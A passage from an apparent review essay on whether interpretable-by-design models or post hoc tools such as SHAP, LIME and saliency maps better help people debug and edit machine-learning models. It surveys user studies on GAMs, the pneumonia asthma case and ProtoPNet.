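# Do interpretable-by-design models beat analysis of ordinary networks at debugging and editing?

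## What is being compared and what a fair test needs

Interpretability is the study of how a trained machine-learning model turns an input into an output. Some researchers build models in a form that a person can read, such as a short list of points to add up, and accept the limits of that form. Others train whatever performs best, usually a neural network with millions or billions of numerical weights, and examine it afterwards with separate tools. Supporters of both approaches expect that understanding a model should make it easier to find its faults, correct its outputs and change its behaviour. Only a few experiments bear on which approach helps more.

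The two approaches are usually called *interpretable by design* and *post hoc analysis*. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by causal role. A model is interpretable by design if its readable parts help compute the output, so that changing one of them changes the output. A post hoc tool takes no part in that computation. An ordinary network, in which most weights are nonzero and no part is intended for human readers, is called a *dense model*.

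### One example of each

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a score for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. An algorithm chose the items and points from data, but anyone can add up the points. The score gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets 2 points, while the same person at 30 would get 1.

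This is a small additive model. Additive models have the form F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), where each fᵢ depends on a single feature, so a reader can plot it as a curve. If a reviewer suspects that the ordinance item mostly measures how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, she can remove the item and calculate by hand whose score will fall and by how much.

The other route is to analyze an ordinary network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-layer network to tell birds from dogs in photographs. A reader can't interpret any of its weights individually, but can use a tool that produces a *saliency map*. For each pixel, the tool computes how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly (the absolute gradient, |∂F/∂x|), and draws the results as a heat map over the picture. The output is most sensitive to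 the bright areas, but the map doesn't show how the network uses them.

Three other post hoc tools will come up often. SHAP divides one prediction among the input features, using the Shapley value from game theory. Add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and note how far the output moves when feature i joins; its share is the average of those moves. Formally,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

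where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so SHAP approximates. Its result looks much like the points in the arrest score, except that it holds for one case, while the score's points hold for everybody.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe detects correlation, so it can succeed on information that the network never uses. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that reconstructs the first network's activations h from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)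 give the standard training objective in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in D(z), the reconstruction of h, and the second penalises using many features z at once. Researchers then try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it. The reconstruction is never exact, so the dictionary misses some of what the original network computes.

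### Rudin's argument and the reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, used the arrest score in arguing that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop explaining black boxes. Her paper, published in a journal in 2019, remains the standard statement of the case. She wrote that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which explanations belong to the other 10%. Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. In her example, two saliency maps for the same photograph look nearly identical, although one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Anyone debugging an explained black box also has to troubleshoot both the original model and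 the one that explains it.

She also denied that readability generally reduces accuracy, at least for tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs. In a project on electrical faults in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models and then repairing the data improved performance significantly.

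That project is the closest her paper comes to evidence about debugging, but it is a report from practice with no comparison group. In another of her cases, a medical network had picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which describes the equipment, not the patient. Rudin remarks that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this. If so, an interpretable model would have had no advantage over an explainable one in finding that fault.

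Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already answered this argument in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, which urged developers to keep the most accurate model they have and explain it separately. They argued that no short list of rules could judge the sentiment of a sentence well, because the vocabulary is large and words such as "not" interact with others. A separate explanation method also still works when the model is replaced, and it can give different users different kinds of explanation. Two later surveys, *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023), add that post hoc tools do not change the trained model's performance. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that there may be no alternative to such tools for an old or inaccessible system.

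Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin's point about fidelity by arguing that science relies on useful approximations, and that an approximate explanation can justify a belief if people test it against evidence. Oh limits this defence to models for scientific discovery and excludes generative models, so it supports learning about the world from a model more than it supports repairing one. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a transparent model makes it easier to build in corrections from users, which matters a great deal for editing.

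The strength of the reply depends on the *capability gap*, the difference in task performance between the transparent model and the dense one. For tabular data the gap is often small. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates the case that accuracy and simplicity do not generally conflict, provided "simple" includes additive models and well-optimised decision trees. The gap is harder to close for language. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that interpretable designs typically underperform black boxes on large, complex tasks. Gao and colleagues are more hopeful and point to designs with competitive performance, but note that researchers have tried most of them only at small or moderate scale.

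### Debugging, interventions and edits

*Debugging* here means finding a fault in a model and its cause, and the measure of success is the number of faults found or removed. Adebayo and colleagues sort faults by where they enter. Some come from the training data, such as wrong labels or a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label but is not a valid reason for it. Others are in the model itself, such as weights that a coding error has reset. Others appear only in use, when inputs differ from anything in training.

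An *intervention* changes an internal value for one input without changing the weights. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. An *edit* is a lasting change that should alter one behaviour on all relevant inputs. Removing the ordinance item from the arrest score is an edit, and so is rewriting a weight matrix in a language model. A successful intervention does not guarantee a successful edit. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism supported by good causal evidence may not give reliable control, and that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

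Judging an edit takes three measurements. Suppose a company moves its head office from Leeds to York, and an engineer edits a language model to reflect the move.

- **Success on the target:** how often the model now answers "York" to the question the engineer used for the edit.
- **Generalisation:** how often it does so for new wordings and new contexts, such as "Which city is the firm run from?"
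- **Collateral damage:** how much other behaviour has changed for the worse, for example other Leeds firms that have moved to York as well, or a general loss of fluency.

A model that answers "York" to everything would score perfectly on the first two, and an unedited model would score perfectly on the third. Larger changes to the weights often make an edit more successful but also do more damage, so a comparison between two editing methods means little unless it holds the damage equal or reports both success and damage.

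### Why proxy scores do not settle it

Most evaluations measure something easier than success at a real task. According to Gao and colleagues, work on interpretable language models relies mainly on *proxy scores*, such as sparsity or modularity, which stand in for that success. A model can improve on a proxy without helping anyone do the task better. Circuit size is one such proxy, where a circuit is the part of a network that carries out one job. A small circuit can reproduce the behaviour on the test examples and still miss edge cases and backup pathways, where the fault may be. Similarly, a feature that is easy to describe may play no part in the computation. Barez and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoders with better reconstruction at a given sparsity do not reliably do better on downstream tasks.

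Clear pictures have the same weakness, as an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues shows. They planted a shortcut in the training images by placing every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the shortcut and could sort backgrounds containing no animal with 97% accuracy. Saliency maps and related methods put weight on the background. All fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map of the shortcut, on a scale where 1 means identical images.

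Fifty-four people then took part in a test, playing quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. Across the three kinds of map, median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. People may rely more on maps when the subject is less familiar than dog breeds and they cannot check the answer themselves. Every participant had a map, so the study doesn't show what they would have decided without one.

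People's own sense of how well they understand a model is also an unreliable measure. In a user study in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants found post hoc explanations about as interpretable as a transparent model, but the post hoc group did much worse when tested on what they had understood.

### The ideal experiment

A study that gives one group a transparent model and another group a dense model with SHAP changes both the model and the means of understanding it. Separating their effects takes four groups, one for each combination.

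| | Native reading | Post hoc tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent model** | Read the model's own parts, such as the points in a score | Run SHAP or a similar tool on the transparent model |
| **Dense model** | Inspect raw weights and activations | Run the same tool on the dense model |

Comparing down a column shows what the model contributes, and comparing along a row shows what the tool contributes. The bottom-left cell is the baseline for the tool next to it, however unpromising it looks. Studies usually fill only part of the table. For example, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) kept the type of post hoc explanation fixed and varied how the model was trained. Participants needed 8.00 steps on average to complete a task with a model trained to suit such explanations, compared with 11.45 with a normally trained one. This is a clean comparison of models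 within one column, but neither model was transparent.

Both models must contain the same fault, and the experimenters should check that both have learned it, as was done with empty backgrounds for the birds and dogs. The groups need the same time and similar skills, and the models should be about equally capable, which can be hard to arrange. Some participants should get a model without the fault, so that false alarms count against a method. Counting false alarms matters for transparent models too, because a readable label can mislead when other information leaks through. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two workable tasks: naming the wrong reason behind a model's decisions, and picking the bug-free model from two with similar validation scores.

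Each model also needs a control group that sees predictions and no explanation. An early study suggested that SHAP and additive models both help people spot errors in data, but it had no such group. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a follow-up that added the control for one of the errors, missing values. Users of SHAP and of additive models both beat the people who saw only predictions, so both methods helped, at least with that error. For edits, the natural control is a method that requires no understanding of the model's internals, such as fine-tuning or changing the prompt. This is a demanding control because, as Barez and colleagues note, prompting often outperforms methods that intervene on the model's internals.

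The following numbers are invented. They give the percentage of participants who find a planted fault within half an hour.

| Invented data | No explanation | Native reading | Post hoc tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparent model** | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| **Dense model** | 15 | 20 | 45 |

A study that ran only two of these groups, transparent with native reading (60) and dense with the tool (45), would wrongly attribute the 15-point difference to readable parts. Half the participants find the fault in the transparent model from its predictions alone, and reading its parts adds only 10 points. The tool adds 30 points on the dense model and 25 on the transparent one. Someone choosing a system should still take the transparent model and use the tool on it, a combination the two-group study would not have tested. If both control groups had scored 15, the same 60 and 45 would mean that native reading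 added 45 points and the tool 30, and it would be correct to attribute the difference to readable parts.

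## Tabular models: readable models against black boxes and SHAP

Readable and opaque models are easiest to compare on tables of named features, such as patient records or loan applications, because there a readable model can often predict almost as well as an opaque one. The usual readable model is a *generalised additive model* (GAM). Like the arrest score, it adds one term per feature to a baseline: f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Each fᵢ can be a curve of any shape, rather than the straight line of linear regression, so risk can rise steeply after age 65 and then level off. If the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, f(x) is the log-odds and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as small heat maps. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) notes that terms for three or more features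 at once make the model unreadable.

The capability gap varies by dataset. On credit data from FICO, Dubey and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.800 for a GAM with pairwise terms and 0.794 for a neural network. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) On a dataset of forest types, a GAM without pairwise terms classified 74% of cases correctly, and the neural network 97%. A larger version of their own additive method reached 94%, but it needed three-way terms.

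### Reading and editing one curve

The best-known case is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), which describes an additive model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Its term for asthma was negative, so it scored asthma patients as lower risk. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the asthma patients in the data had died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat at home would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

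An analyst can correct this by editing the asthma term. In an invented example, the term is −0.8 and everything else about a patient adds up to −1.5, so the model's total is −2.3, a 9% risk of death. Setting the asthma term to zero makes the risk 18%. If doctors think asthma should raise the risk and set the term to +0.4, it becomes 25%. As with an item in the arrest score, the analyst knows in advance that the edit will change only asthma patients' predictions, and that their log-odds will all change by the same amount. It's hard to get such a guarantee from a dense model.

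The analyst should change the asthma term after training, because if she drops the asthma column and retrains, correlated columns, such as inhaler prescriptions, can take over its effect. She also can't judge the edit by accuracy on held-out records. Asthma patients in those records received intensive care too, so a correct edit may well lower the measured accuracy. A curve that looks sensible is weak reassurance, because additive models that fit equally well can show different curves.

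GAM Changer, a tool that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets users make this kind of edit without writing code. They select part of a curve and drag, flatten or smooth it, or force it to keep rising, while the tool displays the effect on the model's performance. A description of the tool can't establish whether people who edit curves this way end up with better models than people who repair a black box.

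The pneumonia case can't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group. Researchers had already found the asthma pattern in the 1990s, when a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced it as an explicit rule. They chose not to use a more accurate neural network because they feared it had learned similar patterns they couldn't see. SHAP didn't exist yet, but it would probably have given asthma a negative value in that network and alerted researchers to the problem, because SHAP shows the effect of a single named feature most easily. Fixing the network would have been harder, because changing a SHAP value doesn't change the network. Engineers would have had to retrain it on altered data or add a rule to override it.

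### How much of a model SHAP can recover

There is an exact link between the two approaches. Suppose the features are independent and the model is a GAM. When feature i joins the set of known features, its average contribution gives way to its actual contribution, and the size of that step is the same whichever features joined earlier. Every order gives the same answer, so the Shapley value is

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)].

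SHAP therefore returns the curve, shifted so that its average is zero. If a black box has learned that asthma matters only in older patients, SHAP divides that joint effect between age and asthma. The reader then can't use one patient's SHAP value for asthma to work out the effect of asthma at another age.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) turns this link into a practical test, in which users train a GAM on the same data and compare its accuracy with the black box's. If the GAM matches the black box, SHAP's output is generally trustworthy on that data. If it falls well short, users should be wary of SHAP. This weakens the case for keeping a black box and explaining it with SHAP, because SHAP is most reliable on the datasets where a GAM would match the black box's accuracy.

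*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) is more favorable to SHAP. It measures what the explanations convey by building a predictor from them alone. That predictor reached an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for a directly trained GAM. On these figures, a user can keep the more accurate black box and see nearly as much as with the GAM. But the explanations still miss some of the black box's predictive skill, equal to 0.022 of AUC, and a fault in that part of the model would not appear in the plots.

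SHAP's approximations can also be poor. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a test on a transparent model whose true ranking of features by importance was known. It measures agreement with that ranking using Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A general-purpose version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME, a tool that fits a small linear model around one case, stayed near 0.63 however many samples it had. Its top ten features had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the true top ten, or about six features in common. Someone who used LIME to choose which features to investigate would have started with several wrong ones, even though they could have read the model directly.

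### Can people use what they see?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people do with a readable model, in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups of about 250 people each saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, shown either with its coefficients or as a black box, with one group for each combination. The fifth group, of 252, had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so the four model groups differed only in how the model was displayed.

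The experiment ended by testing whether participants could catch errors. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which both models overpriced badly. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed *closer* to this bad prediction than those who could not (p = 0.003). The groups did not differ significantly on a milder case, a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

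The researchers suspected two causes. The coefficients may have distracted people from the odd floor plan. Participants also had to guess the model's output before giving their own price, and those who could see the coefficients guessed well, so having the model's high number in mind may have raised their own price. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, had no guessing step. The disadvantage came back, but a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed it. Because the disadvantage appeared without any guessing, distraction looks like the more important cause.

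This is strong evidence that visible workings don't automatically help, and can hurt. It isn't evidence for post hoc analysis, because the black-box groups saw only the apartment and the prediction, with no post hoc tool. The experiment didn't test whether SHAP would have distracted people just as much.

The participants were also laypeople correcting single prices, and nobody asked them to find out what was wrong with the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did that themselves by reading the coefficients. They saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and designed the trick apartment around that error. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. This anecdote is weaker evidence than the randomised trial, but it is much closer to debugging.

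### Predicting a model is not debugging it

Many user studies measure whether people can predict a model's output. The one by Dubey and colleagues, then at Meta, is a good example because it included a post hoc tool. Their additive model, SPAM, has terms for pairs of features and uses a compressed representation to keep the number of weights manageable. A neural network first converted photographs of birds into named attributes, such as beak shape, and the competing models classified the species from those attributes rather than from an ordinary table.

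Participants studied eight pictures with explanations, four for each of two species. They then saw five new explanations without pictures and said which species the model had predicted. Each explanation listed the seven most important terms. The experimenters recruited 150 people for each condition, dropped anyone who got the first answer wrong, and scored the rest on their other four answers. Mean accuracy was 0.71 for SPAM, 0.67 for a linear model and 0.65 for LIME on a dense network, compared with 0.5 for guessing. SPAM's lead over LIME was statistically clear (p = 0.0002), but its lead over the linear model was less clear (p = 0.04).

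That is a modest advantage in conveying what the model did. About three of SPAM's seven terms were pairs of attributes, so its users saw more attributes than LIME's users did. The researchers checked whether showing more terms would explain the result and found that accuracy peaked at seven terms for both methods.

None of this required participants to notice a mistake. They couldn't see the test pictures, so they couldn't know whether the model had named the right bird. Debugging requires comparing what the model does with what it should do. Someone who has learned that asthma lowers the pneumonia score can predict that model perfectly and still wrongly send asthma patients home. An analyst who can't predict any of a model's outputs can still notice that a table lists the same employer under three names.

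In the apartment experiments, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but people who saw coefficients were worse at correcting its large mistake. Improving a test of how well people understand a model can even make it harder for them to spot its mistakes. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP with 46 participants on a dense network that sorted Boston housing by price. In a trial run, people relied on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This better tested whether people could read the explanations, but it also removed the knowledge they would need to recognise an unreasonable effect.

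### Data scientists and planted problems

Experiments with planted problems come closer. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company work with 1994 US census records and a model that predicted who earned over $50,000. Six had a GAM with its built-in plots, and five had SHAP plots of LightGBM, a black box made of many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904).

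The researchers had added problems to the data that practitioners commonly face. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. The questions pointed participants to the relevant feature, and any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer counted as finding the problem.

| Problem in Kaur, Nori and colleagues | Found by (of 11) |
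|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| One employer type under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to guide improvements | 8 |

The last two depend more on general good sense than on reading a plot. On the other four, participants succeeded 11 times out of 44. The published counts combine the results for both tools, and with only five or six people using each tool, separate counts would mean little.

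Participants over-trusted both GAMs and SHAP. One GAM user noticed the spike at 38, did not know why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense". A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age and declared that all was good when the result matched SHAP's, but it matched because the test used the same corrupted data. On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

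A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience then compared the tools. GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly, reported less mental effort and were more confident that they understood. Some respondents saw plots with shuffled feature names, which made the least important features appear to be the most important. Given these plots, GAM users had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did, which counts in the GAM's favour. But few people in any group voiced suspicion about the data or the model, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they did so or in how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score axis meant on any type of plot.

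So the GAM was easier to read, and its users were somewhat less likely to be fooled by nonsense, but the survey did not show that they acted on it. Neither part of the study had a group without a tool. The later follow-up on missing values added such a group, and both tools beat predictions alone.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. The study randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups, reused the census data with two of the problems (missing values and the duplicated education column), and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Two groups had static plots, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. Two others had interactive dashboards built on the same models. The control group had a comparable black box and no ready-made explanations.

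| Group in Kaur, Conrad and colleagues | People | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made tool | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| GAM plots | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Dashboard on the GAM | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Dashboard on the black box with SHAP | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 |

The GAM led SHAP by 1.8 points. Given the spread of scores, a 95% interval for that difference runs from about −8 to +12 points, so the true difference could be a useful advantage for the GAM or a moderate one for SHAP. The wrong answers hint at an advantage for the GAM. The multiple-choice options included both plausible mistakes and plainly wrong answers, and GAM users picked a plainly wrong one 10% of the time, compared with 19% for SHAP users. The researchers didn't test that difference.

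The control group's lead is much larger and seems to contradict the follow-up on missing values, but the two control groups were different. In the follow-up, they saw only predictions. Here they could write code and open hints that led to feature importances and other explanations, and some used a separate explainer. They also spent about five times as long. The result is best read as comparing people who had to investigate for themselves with people who received finished plots and stopped early, which should worry supporters of both approaches about equally. It also measures correct answers to questions, which only partly overlaps with finding the planted errors. People who answered more accurately tended to be more suspicious of errors in the data, but the correlation was weak (0.30).

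### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tended to examine either readable models or post hoc explanations, but not both. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) studied post hoc explanations by swapping the labels of an important and an unimportant feature in housing data and asking users of LIME and SHAP whether the system worked as intended. Each person saw both the sound and the altered version, which is a good way to catch false alarms, but no one was given an additive model.

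In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave SHAP to 23 data scientists. Novices answered 81% of questions about the data and model correctly and experts 74%, but with so few people the gap could easily be chance. It is more informative that novices studied the plots thoroughly and used them to guide their exploration, while experts skimmed them to check hypotheses they already had. The result of comparing SHAP with a GAM could therefore depend on whether the participants are novices or experts.

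*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from 42 professionals who used a generalised additive model (GAM) to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible, such as one that showed demand rising in high winds. Participants practised on sixteen cases with feedback and then made predictions without it. Their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to pick from six options the feature range where the model was most wrong, they were right about 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

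This study measured fault-finding directly. Participants did better than chance but missed two in three faults. It's unclear how much the curves helped, because all participants saw them, knew the model was imperfect, and could have guessed without them that few people cycle in very strong wind. The two groups differed only in whether a chatbot or a written list of questions and answers helped them with the plots, and this made no detectable difference. To compare the two approaches, the study would need two more groups, one given SHAP plots of a black box trained on the same thinned data and one given only predictions.

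## Prototype networks: spotting wrong predictions and removing bad prototypes

An additive model needs features that are meaningful individually, which the pixels of a photograph are not. A person can't judge how much a single pixel should count towards "woodpecker". Prototype networks instead learn features that each measure how closely part of the picture resembles part of a training picture. They then add these features up, much as the arrest score adds its points. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018).

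### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. The convolutional layers of an ordinary image network first turn each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one patch of the picture. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length.

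For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity:

s = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 values, so a prototype of a red head can match a head anywhere in the picture. The score for species k is then a weighted sum over all the prototypes,

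score_k = Σⱼ w_kj sⱼ,

and a final step turns the 200 scores into probabilities. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.5 and the wing matched another with 4.4. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, they add 10.9 points to the woodpecker's score.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, pulling patches towards prototypes of their own species and pushing them away from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of its species, so a reader can look at it. The third adjusts the weights, driving most of those that link a prototype to other species towards zero.

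*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third depends on what the convolutional layers have learned. Those layers are as opaque as any dense network, so two patches can have a high similarity score without looking alike to a person.

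ProtoPNet and ordinary networks differed little in accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared six pairs, and the two networks in each pair had the same convolutional layers and training images. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 points above the ordinary network's to 3.5 points below. Later designs have changed how prototypes are learned and combined, and ProtoT applies them to language.

### Do prototypes expose a wrong prediction?

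Someone who sees which patches a network matched might notice that a match is absurd and reject the prediction. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this with 950 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They ran 19 small studies of 50 people each, covering four methods:

- Grad-CAM, a post hoc tool, draws a heat map of the regions that contributed to an ordinary network's prediction.
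- BagNet is interpretable by design and also produces a heat map, but it adds up the values in the map to reach its prediction.
- ProtoPNet shows matches between patches and prototypes.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether a part is present.

In one task, participants saw a bird, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four candidate predictions for the same bird, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about birds.

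| Bird photographs in Kim and colleagues | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right answer of four, model correct | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right answer of four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not run | not run |

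People believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. The share they believed was lowest with ProtoPNet, 13.6 points below Grad-CAM. With 50 people in each group, a 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 26 points, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. ProtoTree's users hardly distinguished between right and wrong predictions.

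Grad-CAM users were well ahead at picking the right answer from four when the network was correct. When the network was wrong, they did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. They could still identify the network's choice 54% of the time, so the heat maps gave them some information about what the network had predicted but almost none about whether it was right. That last row of the table matters most for debugging, and it has no figures for either prototype network.

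The methods in the table are also less comparable than they look, because each explained a different network with different mistakes. The researchers also simplified the prototype explanations, because people in pilot studies found them overwhelming. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with their source pictures, heat maps, similarity scores and weights, but participants saw only the matches. ProtoTree's users saw the network's earlier decisions and judged the last two themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the similarity values and sorting the prototypes by species misrepresents how these networks classify. The objection is fair, since nobody can check a weighted sum without the numbers. But even the simplified ProtoPNet study took people 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM study, and the full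 explanation would have taken longer.

In another study, participants had to mark the first step in ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with, which is close to locating a fault. Their accuracy was 52.8%, statistically no better than chance. They scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree, so they probably had trouble judging the prototypes.

*HIVE* had no group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for its answers. It therefore can't show whether explanations made people more willing to accept mistakes. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) had a suitable control, but it tested an ordinary dense network. In two experiments with 349 people, participants rated the correctness of the network's readings of handwritten digits on a five-point scale. Some saw the three training digits that a post hoc tool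 had picked out as most similar for the network, and others saw three unrelated digits. The relevant examples raised the average rating of wrong readings from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. They had no detectable effect on the ratings of correct readings.

In one example, the network read a 6 as a 0, and the tool displayed training zeros that looked like sixes, which made the mistake seem understandable. The effect was small, and people still firmly rejected the errors, as one would expect when they can read the digits themselves. But it shows that "this looks like that" explanations can make a mistake more persuasive even when the network has no prototypes.

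### Finding a shortcut with plain example images

A reviewer can also ask what a network relies on across many pictures. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) studied this with computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Both are made of eight blocks, and they differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. The researchers made colour a shortcut by making Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue when the legs were ambiguous. Block shape also correlated with the species, but only when the legs already made the species clear.

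They then changed one attribute at a time to check what the trained network had learned. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour flipped 7.1%, and changing the block shape flipped 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so the correct answer was that the background did not matter.

The researchers kept 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, excluding those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. Each person saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". The second showed *counterfactuals*, versions of a picture altered step by step to change the prediction. The network was invertible, so the researchers could shift its internal features along the classifier's weights and convert the result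 back into a picture. The third display highlighted regions matching "concepts" that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations. Participants marked each attribute as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

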